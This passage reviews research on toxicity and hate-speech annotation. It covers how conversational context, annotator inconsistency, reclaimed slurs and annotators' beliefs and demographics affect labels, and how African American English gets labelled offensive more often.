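Posts are often ambiguous because the rest of the conversation is missing. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile but answers a question about a film title. Conversely, *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) quotes an exchange in which "Great argument!" looks like praise but is probably sarcastic, because it answers a comment that called someone "inherently stupid".

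Annotators usually don't know who wrote a post. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, had to label a tweet that read "I miss you b\*\*\*\*!!" A close friend could write that with affection, and a stranger could write it to harass someone. Not knowing the speaker can also lead annotators to mistake African American English for abuse. Caselli and his co-authors decided to label a post "not abusive" whenever they could not interpret it without context. This rule makes labels more consistent, but "not abusive" then covers both harmless posts and posts that annotators could not interpret.

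An ironic post can mean the opposite of what it literally says. One user replied to a news item about a university trustee's sympathy for victims of sexual abuse by writing that those "damn victims" were "the worst". The tweet mocks the trustee, but without the news item it reads as an attack on the victims.

Some posts are hostile but contain no hostile words. Caselli and his co-authors labelled as implicit abuse a tweet whose writer wondered how many children a certain man had molested. Other posts use a code, such as "blue-haired pronoun-havers" for liberals, an example listed in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025). Annotators may miss the target because they don't know the code, or know the code and see it where the writer didn't intend it.

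People also repeat hostile words to report or condemn them, as in "A man on the bus told me to go back where I came from." Caselli and colleagues call a post not abusive if the abuse appears only inside a quotation and nothing suggests that the writer agrees. Parent and colleagues also exclude counter-speech (posts that point out discrimination) from abuse. One tweet called four in ten British people racists and hinted that these were the Conservative voters. It condemns racism, yet both teams list it as implicit abuse. Because it also insults a group of voters, an annotator could defend either label.

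A similar problem arises when a post criticises a policy. Under the guidelines of Parent and colleagues, "Gun control is stupid" is not abuse of a group, but calling the people who believe in gun control stupid is. The five annotators still disagreed about a sarcastic tweet asking whether "we need more gun control" when it fails to stop criminals. At least one labelled it abuse of a group, at least one some other abuse, and at least one not abusive. The tweet replied to another user, and the annotators could not see what that user had written.

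Agreement on implicit abuse is moderate even among people who know the guidelines well. Three researchers on Caselli's team labelled 100 tweets as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive. They all agreed on 63, with a kappa of 0.61. They disagreed mainly about irony, about mild insults such as "weirdo", and about where a negative opinion becomes abuse. After discussing the tweets, they relabelled the same 100 and reached a kappa of 0.86, though this doesn't measure how well they would agree on new tweets. Two of the three had at first seen no abuse in a sarcastic tweet about gun control, but after the discussion its final label was "implicit". Parent and colleagues later took 798 tweets that Caselli's team had labelled implicitly abusive. Their five annotators, all with a background in linguistics, reached a kappa of 0.54 on whether the abuse targeted a group.

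### Labelling the same posts with and without context

Researchers have tested the effect of missing context by having annotators label the same posts with and without it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 250 Wikipedia comments to two groups of crowd workers, and only one group saw the previous comment and the discussion title. Xenos and colleagues took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments, and had new annotators label them with the previous post in view.

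In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021), workers from the same pool labeled 8,018 tweets from the dataset of Founta and colleagues with and without context, in two rounds about three months apart. In *Quantifying the impact of context* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022), ten trained students labeled YouTube comments about the COVID-19 pandemic with and without context, but no student received the same comment twice. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) tested comments from Reddit.

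| Study | Posts | Context | Effect of adding context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | previous comment and discussion title | 5.2% of labels changed: 9 to toxic, 4 to not toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 Civil Comments posts | previous post | 5.3% of labels changed; the share of annotators choosing "toxic" fell for 24.3% of posts and rose for 9.6% |
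| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | earlier tweets in the thread | abusive share fell from 18% to 10% |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | 10,759 YouTube comments | whole thread | more comments labelled as hate speech, and higher agreement |
| Madhyastha and colleagues | 1,500 Reddit comments | title and image of the original submission | more comments judged toxic |

Whether context makes workers label more or fewer posts abusive seems to depend on how the posts are worded. Many of the tweets contained swear words, and workers who saw a tweet alone mostly labelled it by those words. The correlation between swearing and the label "abusive" was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. One such tweet, "I'm f\*\*\*ing hanging up now", turned out to be a joke about a phone call. Wikipedia comments are politer, so workers given context find fewer harmless swear words and more sarcasm. Missing data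 may also have exaggerated the fall in abusive labels on Twitter. Menini and his co-authors could still retrieve 55% of the harmless tweets but only 38% of the abusive ones, and the worst abuse, which would be abusive in any context, was probably the most likely to be missing.

Menini and colleagues also report that annotators labelled tweets abusive less often when there was more context, with rates of 12% for tweets with one earlier tweet and 6% for those with more than five. Part of that difference was present without the context, when the rates for the same two groups were 20% and 14%. Context still had a larger proportional effect in the longer threads, where it reduced the rate by more than half.

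The change is only about 5% because most posts in these samples are harmless with or without context. Of the 250 Wikipedia comments, only 20 were toxic in at least one condition, and 7 of those were toxic in both. The proportion is almost the same for the tweets, with about 600 abusive in both conditions out of 1,670 abusive in either. Context therefore affects the labels of a large share of the posts that a toxicity dataset is meant to identify.

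Some of these changes have other causes. The Xenos study used different annotators from the original ones, and five per post instead of ten. Suppose that one person in 20 would call a certain post toxic, with or without context. The chance that at least one annotator would do so is 40% with ten annotators but only 23% with five. The score would therefore drop to zero more often than it rose from zero, even if context had no effect.

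Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed in Menini's data to find out why. In 81% of them, the label had gone from toxic to not toxic. One of the three researchers judged that context had been necessary in 55% of the cases, that the first label was wrong in 21%, and that the tweet was unclear with or without context in 14%, often because it referred to events outside the conversation. In the remaining 10%, context had misled the annotators. For example, after reading earlier tweets that accused a politician of sexual assault, they no longer labelled a tweet toxic that called him "a disgusting excuse for a human". These proportions rest on one person's judgement, but they suggest that context was needed for roughly 7% of all tweets in the dataset.

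The YouTube experiment gives the best evidence that context improves labels as well as changing them. Eight of the ten students agreed more with their colleagues when they saw the thread. Without it, they leaned towards "no hate speech", especially for comments that incited violence. Ljubešić and colleagues also found that labelling with and without the thread cost about the same.

### Annotators who change their own labels

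People sometimes change a label when neither the post nor its context has changed. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked bilingual speakers of German and English to label 96 comments as hateful or not, then again at least two weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check repeated their label 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49), with individual rates ranging from 20% to 91.6%. Showing half of the comments in the other language the second time did not lower consistency.

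As long as each label is an independent judgement, two annotators cannot on average agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. Suppose two annotators hold the same view of every comment, but each gives the opposite label 15% of the time because of inattention or doubt. They agree when both follow their view (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225) or both give the opposite label (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225), for a total of 74.5% of the time. In the experiment, pairs of annotators agreed 64.2% of the time. Such inconsistency could therefore account for about 70% of the disagreement between them, and differences of opinion would explain the rest.

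The same ceiling limits classifiers. A classifier that perfectly predicted each annotator's settled view would still match only 85% of that annotator's labels in this example. The true ceiling could be lower than the experiment suggests, because annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it.

Combining annotators' labels makes them more consistent. The majority vote of the 22 annotators stayed the same for 88.4% of comments, with a kappa of 0.77, though a dataset with three labels per post would gain less. Supervision may also help. Abercrombie and his co-authors gave their annotators only a short definition and two examples, but they cite an earlier project on abusive language in which closely supervised experts reached a kappa of 0.89 with their own earlier labels.

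Asking annotators to label the same post more than once helps to separate two kinds of difficult post. If annotators disagree with each other but each gives the same answer every time, the post probably divides opinion. If they also contradict themselves, the post is probably ambiguous. Disagreement between annotators and inconsistency in their own answers often occurred together, with a correlation of 0.62 across comments.

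These results make the context experiments harder to interpret, because some of the labels that changed when context was added would probably have changed anyway. Even with 22 people voting and no new context, the result changed for 11.6% of comments, and Menini's team relied on votes of three. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because about 41% of the comments in Abercrombie's study were originally labelled hateful, so more of them may have been borderline.

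### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them as a friendly or proud name for themselves, as when a gay man greets his friends with an anti-gay slur. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether other members of the group recognise such uses and agree about them. They recruited 21 people from three networks, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Each person labelled 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed (the n-word, the b-word or the anti-gay f-word). Six to nine people labelled each set, without training.

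The annotators saw only the text, so the researchers asked them whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if the writer belonged to the community, and whether they would if the writer did not. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for these two questions and two others.

| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
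| Which kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the writer is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the writer is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

No value comes near the usual minimum of 0.667, and the negative one means that annotators agreed less than they would by chance. They all had the same information about the writer's group, so uncertainty about membership can't explain the disagreement. Some of it came from differences in background knowledge. One reader took a tweet saying that women "want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another found it meaningless. In interviews, seven annotators also said that their upbringing and experience had shaped their feelings about the words.

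To find out what predicted the judgements, Chance and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees and counted how often it used each feature. It used the writer's assumed group most often, partly because every post entered the data twice with only this feature changed. The next most used features were whether the annotator thought the slur was used in a derogatory way and whether the writer aimed it at themselves. The writer's assumed group mattered more for the b-word and the f-word, and perceived derogatory use mattered more for the n-word.

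These patterns are tentative. The researchers report that their results are not statistically significant, and people active in AI networks may not be typical of their communities. The low alphas probably also reflect some inconsistency by individual annotators, which can't be separated from disagreement between annotators because nobody labelled the posts twice. Still, the study gives a good reason not to assume that one or two members of a community can supply the correct labels for all of it.

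The imagined writer also affected how closely Perspective's scores matched the annotators' judgments. For posts with the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when they imagined that an outsider wrote it and 0.42 when they imagined that a Black writer did. Perspective received only the text, so each post's score was the same in both cases.

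### Whether toxicity belongs to the text or to the exchange

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, conclude from problems like these that no text is toxic in itself. They define a message as toxic for an audience if that audience thinks it breaks a norm and feels stress as a result. They score the perceived breach and the stress from 0 to 1, then combine the scores with a function, such as multiplication, that is zero whenever either score is zero. With multiplication, the message would have a toxicity of 0.4 for a reader who sees a serious breach (0.8) and feels moderate stress (0.5), and 0 for a friend who sees no breach. The score for a group is a weighted average over its members.

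The evidence supports part of this claim. About two thirds of the Wikipedia comments and tweets that annotators called toxic in one condition lost that label in the other, although some of the changes came from annotators' inconsistency. In the experiment on slurs, many answers changed when only the imagined writer changed and the words stayed the same.

Annotators can often label a post from its text alone. In the Civil Comments data, 94.7% of posts kept the same label when annotators saw the previous post, mostly because they were plainly harmless. Annotators can also recognise a direct threat without reading the thread.

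The definition also has odd consequences. Berezin and colleagues accept that an insult in Chinese has low toxicity if the recipient can't read it. The definition also implies that abuse stops being toxic to someone so used to it that they no longer feel stress, though a platform would still have good reason to remove it. Their paper proposes a framework but reports no experiment, so it is unclear how well anyone could measure stress across a large dataset. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that a label on an isolated post is a guess about the exchange it came from. This guess is usually reliable for harmless posts but much less so for apparently toxic ones.

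### What more context can settle

Context helps most when the thread contains the missing fact, such as the question a post answers, who "you" refers to, or the remark an ironic reply mocks. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which posts annotators would judge differently with context. The 250 posts it selected included clearly more such posts than 250 random ones, so dataset makers could show context only where it is likely to matter. However, Pavlopoulos and colleagues noticed in early trials that workers who were given many previous comments tended to ignore them all. The researchers solved this by showing only one previous comment and asking whether it was more or less toxic than the reply.

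A thread often doesn't show who the writer is, how well two users know each other, or what happened outside the conversation. Platforms may hold some of this information, but dataset makers rarely do.

Some disagreements remain even when the facts are clear. In one exchange, a user joked about trying to stop calling women "b\*\*\*\*es", and another replied using the same word. Menini and colleagues treat the reply as harmless because the two are probably friends. The thread shows that neither was attacking the other, but annotators could still disagree about whether the joke demeans women, who are its subject and may also read it.

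Asking annotators how sure they are helps to identify posts that support more than one label. In *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 90 German sentences about women by 43 people, who also rated their own confidence. Of 1,451 ratings that were relatively far from the average of the other annotators, 881 came with high confidence and 570 with low. High and low are relative to each person's usual confidence, so the exact split means little. One sentence that often drew confident but conflicting ratings claimed that women are psychologically unsuited to complex work. Its meaning is plain, and a longer excerpt would probably not have made those annotators agree, because they differed over how hateful the claim is.

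## How annotators' identities and beliefs change their labels

Researchers study annotator bias by comparing the labels of men and women, of conservatives and liberals, or of a target group and outsiders, and some also measure beliefs with questionnaires. Most find differences between groups, but they disagree about how much they can infer from those differences about any individual annotator.

### Seven attitudes and three kinds of post

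The most detailed evidence on beliefs comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 American crowd workers rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained swear words but attacked nobody, and five were in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans but not limited to them. No post fell into more than one category, so the researchers could study each category separately.

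The workers rated how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about seven attitudes. The researchers measured racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, which includes a question about whether minorities have become too demanding in their push for equal rights. Another attitude, language purism, is the belief that there is one correct way to use English.

The researchers then correlated each attitude with the workers' average ratings for each kind of post. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. A dash in the table means the researchers reported no significant correlation.

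| Attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | AAE posts, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free speech, even if offensive | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |
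| Conservative politics, for comparison | −0.44 | 0.08 (narrowly missed significance) | 0.17 |

Workers with stronger racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, and their beliefs account for about a third of the variation between workers in these ratings (0.57² = 0.32). They also rated the AAE posts as more racist, but here their beliefs account for less than 1% of the variation. This first study therefore strongly supports the claim that people with racist beliefs underrate racism against Black people, but only very weakly supports the claim that the same people overrate the toxicity of AAE.

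The correlation is strong partly because the Modern Racism Scale measures agreement with views that also appear in some of the posts. One post reads "I don't get government benefits just for being white", and the scale includes a question about whether minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. Annotators who think so will probably share the view behind the post, and people rarely call their own opinions racist. This still biases the labels, but the bias may not extend to hateful posts that express other views.

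The second study was closer to ordinary dataset building. In it, 173 people labelled 571 posts from existing datasets, and each post received six labels: two from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black annotators. Annotators with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower racism ratings, with a coefficient of −0.185. This coefficient is the expected change in a single rating when the attitude score rises by one unit, so its size depends on the units. The earlier −0.57 is a correlation with a person's average rating over five posts, so the two numbers can't be used to compare the size of the effect across the studies.

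The second study's evidence was weaker, though, and several associations only approached significance. This is unsurprising, since the study had about a quarter as many annotators as the first and measured each attitude with a single question. For AAE posts, it found more associations than the first study did. Conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. They also gave higher racism ratings to posts containing a form of the n-word that Black speakers have reclaimed. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how they rated AAE in either study.

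Sap and colleagues also tested whose ratings Perspective's scores resemble. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. For AAE posts, the scores matched the ratings of women, traditionalists and language purists better than those of other annotators.

The researchers call this a pilot, and the gap for anti-Black posts narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). They suggest that Perspective underestimates anti-Black toxicity the way annotators with racist beliefs do, but a correlation can't establish that. If annotators low in racist beliefs rated nearly all of these posts as very racist, their ratings would vary little, and the correlation could be low even if Perspective gave every post a high score.

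### When conservatives flag more

Conservative annotators are not always more lenient. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 American crowd workers to label tweets sent to seven public figures. In the first round, workers decided whether each of 15 tweets was misogynistic hate speech. In the second, they labeled 15 other tweets as one of five types of hate speech or as "not hate speech". The researchers compared the answers with labels that two of them had made and a legal expert had reviewed.

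Right-leaning workers flagged 41.5% of tweets in the first round, and left-leaning workers flagged 28.9%. Left-leaning workers agreed with the expert labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for right-leaning workers and 57.5% for centrists. This measure favours workers who flag few tweets, because the experts had labelled 90 of the 140 tweets as not hateful. A worker who never flagged anything would have agreed with the experts about 64% of the time, more often than the average right-leaning worker.

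Gender affected labels less than politics did. Women flagged more tweets than men in the first round (42.4% compared with 31.4%) but not significantly more in the second, and neither group agreed more closely with the experts.

Hettiachchi and his co-authors found that workers who scored high on benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection, flagged more tweets (a correlation of 0.48) and agreed less with the experts (−0.47). A prejudice can therefore lead annotators to flag more posts as well as fewer. Moral integrity, the wish to act in line with one's principles, correlated even more strongly with flagging (0.57) and with agreement (−0.61). The researchers think that workers had to suppress their own values to match the expert labels, and that people with high moral integrity found this harder.

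Carelessness could also explain part of these results. Agreement among the workers was very low, with an alpha of about 0.15. Someone clicking at random would have flagged half the tweets in the first round and five sixths in the second, where five of the six options were types of hate speech. In the second round, the share of tweets flagged rose to 68.1% among right-leaning workers and 45.4% among left-leaning workers. The definitions they had just read may have made them stricter, but inattentive workers would also produce this many flags. The researchers excluded nine people who failed attention checks, but two checks per person probably didn't catch every careless worker.

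Right-leaning workers were stricter than left-leaning ones in this study. Sap and colleagues found the same pattern for swearing but the opposite for anti-Black posts, so neither side is stricter about all kinds of post. Abusive tweets to women often contain swear words or sexual insults, and right-leaning workers may have been reacting to that language.

### People who have been targets

Experience of abuse may also change how people label it. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan. People who said they had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, with demographics and opinions held constant. LGBTQ+ people were also more likely to call a comment toxic than other people (1.64 times the odds). People who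 had seen others targeted were less likely to do so than those who had not (0.78 times the odds).

The differences in percentages are smaller than these odds ratios suggest. Someone who would otherwise call 30% of comments toxic would call about 39% toxic if they had been a target, 41% if they were LGBTQ+ and 25% if they had witnessed abuse. The largest ratio was for religion. People for whom it was very important had 1.84 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, compared with those for whom it was not. Neither gender nor being conservative rather than liberal made a significant difference.

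Kumar and his co-authors suggest that former targets empathise with other targets, while witnesses may become desensitised. However, they acknowledge that they asked about these experiences after the rating task. People who had just called many comments toxic may have been more willing to describe something in their own past as toxic, in which case a low threshold for toxicity would explain both their ratings and their reported experiences.

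Kumar's participants rated comments on any subject. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Black people. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post, and members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

Annotators outside the group a post was about usually flagged more than members did, especially for posts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people or Black people. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. For posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, disagreements were split more evenly between posts that only outsiders flagged and posts that only members flagged.

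Two panels of three people sometimes disagree even when they come from the same group, so part of the 27.5% disagreement is expected. If a third of the posts were toxic and every annotator labeled a post correctly 80% of the time, alpha would be about 0.33, within the study's reported range of 0.30 to 0.47. A majority of three would be right 89.6% of the time, and two such panels would disagree on 2 × 0.896 × 0.104, or about 19% of posts. Much of the disagreement could therefore be ordinary inconsistency. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference, because chance would make each panel the stricter one equally often.

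LGBTQ+ people were stricter than others in Kumar's survey, but in *ModelCitizens* they were more lenient than outsiders about posts on their own group. This may be because Kumar asked for people's own opinions, whereas Suvarna and her co-authors asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group. Outsiders had to guess how the group would react, and may have flagged posts to be safe. The posts in *ModelCitizens* also came from a language model, and most had an artificial conversation around them, so the pattern may not hold for real posts.

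The choice of annotators had a modest effect on classifiers. The researchers trained the same language model on different sets of labels and measured how often its labels for 669 posts matched those of group members. The model matched 75.2% of the time when trained on members' labels, 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% when trained on both, which is two posts fewer than with members' labels alone.

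### From group averages to individuals

It is hard to predict one person's ratings from a difference between group averages. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, women rated anti-Black posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if gender made no difference. Concluding from the averages that a particular woman must be strict would be an example of the ecological fallacy.

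Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help to predict individual labels. They took 111,780 labels by 5,002 of Kumar's annotators and trained three versions of a model:

- The basic version learned each annotator's habits separately, from that person's labels on other comments.
- The second version also had a component for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34.
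- The third version had the same extra components, but the researchers shuffled the annotators between groups. This would show whether any improvement came from the demographics or only from having a larger model.

The researchers tried gender, age, education and sexual orientation, and none significantly improved the predictions. The average F1 score was 0.62 for women and 0.68 for men in all three versions of the model. For most groups, the version with shuffled groups had the highest average score, though the differences were too small to be meaningful.

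In this test, the basic version was already trained on about 20 labels from each person, so demographics could help only by adding information missing from those labels. A group average may still be better than nothing for predicting how a new annotator, who has labelled nothing, will label a comment. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested one attribute at a time, on comments about all kinds of subjects. They expect demographics to matter more when the comments are about the groups in question.

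Other evidence suggests that individuals differ more than groups do. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the score above which Perspective counts a comment as toxic. Setting this threshold separately for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, and setting it for each person improved accuracy by 86%. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study by Salminen and others in which crowd workers from 50 countries rated comments. The ratings differed significantly between countries, but more between individuals.

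### What survives when a model includes the annotator

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets to find out which traits of annotators and which features of posts predict ratings. Their statistical models gave every annotator and every post its own baseline. Without a baseline for each annotator, a model would count 50 ratings from one lenient 60-year-old as 50 separate signs that older people are lenient, even though they all come from one person.

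The models also shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero. The researchers counted an effect as remaining after this shrinkage only if there was at least a 90% probability that it lay within a range that excluded zero.

No annotator characteristic survived on its own in POPQUORN, a dataset of 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness by 262 people, or in the Measuring Hate Speech data, which had 1,385 annotators. Most of the surviving effects in both datasets came from features of the text, such as slurs or negative words.

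Annotator characteristics mattered in combination with each other or with the text. In the Measuring Hate Speech data, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. These differences largely cancel out in a model that uses age alone. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

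A characteristic may still affect ratings even if its effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis includes a baseline for each annotator. Pei and Jurgens, who published POPQUORN in 2023, reported differences by race, age and education. Maurer and colleagues repeated that analysis with and without the baselines, and the estimates hardly changed. On a five-point scale, Black annotators' ratings were 0.18 points above the comparison group's without the baselines and 0.19 points above with them. But adding the baselines raised the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, from 0.04 to 0.16.

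With the larger error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 points lower to 0.5 points higher. 262 annotators are too few to show whether the difference is zero or large enough to matter. Kumar's survey had 66 times as many participants, which helps explain why it found differences that POPQUORN could not.

This criticism of earlier research does not apply to the two studies by Sap and colleagues, because the first used one average per person for each kind of post and the second included a baseline for each annotator. In the first study, race accounted for about 1% of the variation between annotators in offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts, gender for 2% to 3%, politics for 14% and racist beliefs for 26%. These shares would be smaller for single labels, which vary more than averages do.

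### Why beliefs may predict labels better than demographics

Demographics probably affect labels largely through beliefs and experiences, so measuring beliefs directly leaves less to guess. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, the correlation between being Black and holding racist beliefs was only −0.19, so an annotator's race is a poor predictor of these beliefs. Balancing a pool of annotators by race alone could therefore leave its range of beliefs much the same.

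Conservative politics and racist beliefs were strongly correlated, at 0.70. The published correlations imply that once people's racist beliefs were known, their politics added almost nothing to predictions of their ratings. Among people with the same racist-beliefs score, the correlation between conservative politics and racism ratings for anti-Black posts would fall from −0.44 to about −0.06. Among people with the same politics, the correlation between racist beliefs and those ratings would still be about −0.41. One reason may be that the Modern Racism Scale includes disputed political questions, so it partly measures politics, and does so more precisely than the labels "liberal" and "conservative".

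*Who and What?* also gives some evidence that annotators' attitudes affect their labels. One of its four datasets, D3CODE, has toxicity ratings from 4,309 people in several countries. Maurer and colleagues split these annotators into two random halves. The only characteristic linked on its own to the ratings in both halves was "care", which is how much importance a person places on protecting vulnerable people from harm.

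In Kumar's data, two characteristics predicted toxicity ratings in all three samples: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment, and whether the annotator wanted it removed. They predict the ratings well because they are nearly the same judgement as the rating itself. Including them in the model also reduces the variation left for demographics to explain. If LGBTQ+ annotators find a comment toxic and want it removed for the same reason, the model attributes their ratings to the wish for removal rather than to their identity.

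Broad attitudes did not always predict labels better than demographics did. In the Measuring Hate Speech data, for example, political ideology did not predict labels on its own. Beliefs seem to predict labels best when they concern the same subject as the post, as with racist beliefs and anti-Black posts.

### Prejudice, unfamiliarity and differences in values

A correlation between a belief and a label does not show that the label is wrong. One annotator may rate a hateful post as harmless because they dislike its target, another because they did not recognise the insult, and a third because they think people should condemn speech only in extreme cases. Dataset makers might exclude the first annotator, inform the second, and keep the third's label as a legitimate point of view. All three give the same label, so dataset makers need evidence beyond the label to tell them apart.

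Unfamiliarity is the easiest cause to test, because it should disappear once the annotator has the missing information. One of the nine workers Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed used little social media and looked up unknown words in Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary. Researchers could explain such terms to half of the annotators and compare the labels. Local knowledge is harder to convey in a definition. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites work by Patton and others that found differences between graduate students and annotators with personal experience of the subject. The 2025 paper recommends having annotators discuss their disagreements, which can reveal that one of them knew something the others did not.

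Asking annotators separately how they would classify a post and what should happen to it helps identify differences in values. Several of the interviewed workers supported free speech and were reluctant to call a tweet hate speech unless it contained a threat or clear hatred. Kumar's participants answered both questions. About 30% would not have removed any comment, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". These people recognised toxicity but opposed removing it, and they might have seemed not to notice it if researchers had asked them only whether a comment was acceptable.

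In the first study by Sap and colleagues, supporters of free speech rated anti-Black posts as less racist. They were not asked whether the posts should be removed, so their views on censorship should not have affected these ratings. Support for free speech also correlated with racist beliefs (0.57). The published figures imply that controlling for racist beliefs would weaken the correlation between support for free speech and racism ratings from −0.47 to about −0.21. Racist beliefs could therefore explain much of this pattern, but probably not all of it.

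A more direct test for prejudice is to change only the target of a post, because someone who defends such speech on principle should defend an attack on white people as readily as one on Black people. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes an experiment of this kind by Roussos and Dovidio. People with more anti-Black prejudice tended to defend the speech as free speech when its target was Black.

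Unequal treatment alone does not prove prejudice. In the same experiment, people with little prejudice thought that free speech protected an attack on a Black target less than it protected one on a white target. They may believe that attacks on a historically mistreated group do more harm, a view built into some definitions of hate speech. Swapping one minority for another of similar standing in a post would be a cleaner test for prejudice, because that belief would give annotators no reason to treat the two versions differently.

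Sang and Stanton's method could help to show why annotators disagree. They replaced the single question about hate speech with a series of statements about the post, for example that it threatens violence or judges people by stereotypes, and tested these on 170 annotators. Two people who agree that a post relies on a stereotype, but not that it is hate speech, are applying different standards. If they disagree about whether it contains a stereotype, one of them may have missed a reference or may share the stereotype. Explaining the reference would help to show which.

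None of these studies ran all of these checks on the same annotators, but unfamiliarity with the wording is unlikely to explain why people with racist beliefs gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Those posts were in plain English, and one said that the writer did not like Black doctors. Unfamiliarity more plausibly explains the higher ratings of AAE posts, since annotators who do not know the dialect may take some of its ordinary words for obscenities. Explaining the vocabulary would correct that mistake. Sap and colleagues also suggest that some annotators may recognise the writer as Black and regard any reference to race as racist, which explaining the vocabulary would not correct.

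## Why African American English is labelled offensive more often

When a few annotators misread AAE, software trained on their labels can repeat the mistake on millions of posts. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, entered both sentences in Perspective, which gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. They then looked for the source of such errors in the labelled data.

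### Estimating dialect from words

Twitter does not record the dialect of a tweet or the race of its author, so researchers estimate dialect from the wording. Most use the model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). To build it, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor started with 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million users sent from known locations in the United States in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the racial make-up of the surrounding census area, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and averaged these figures for each user.

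The model then learned four vocabularies, linked to the Black, white, Hispanic and Asian shares of the population. It assumes that users tend to write like their neighbours but allows for differences between tweets, so a tweet from a mostly Black area gets a low AAE score if it contains few words typical of such areas. Researchers commonly count a tweet as AAE if its score is at least 80%, and call tweets that match the white vocabulary "white-aligned".

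Blodgett and colleagues checked the model against known linguistic features of AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in the AAE vocabulary as in the others. Habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", describes something that happens regularly. It was about 12 times as common in tweets by users with mostly AAE vocabulary as in tweets by users with mostly white-aligned vocabulary.

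A tweet's AAE score is based on its wording and is only a weak indicator of the author's race. Many African Americans seldom use AAE online, and some people of other races use it. Among survey participants who had stated their race, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between a tweet's AAE score and whether its author was African American.

The AAE vocabulary includes swear words, some in altered spellings. A swear word can therefore both raise a tweet's AAE score and lead annotators to label the tweet offensive. This creates a correlation between AAE scores and offensive labels even if no annotator reacts to the dialect itself.

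### From labels to classifiers

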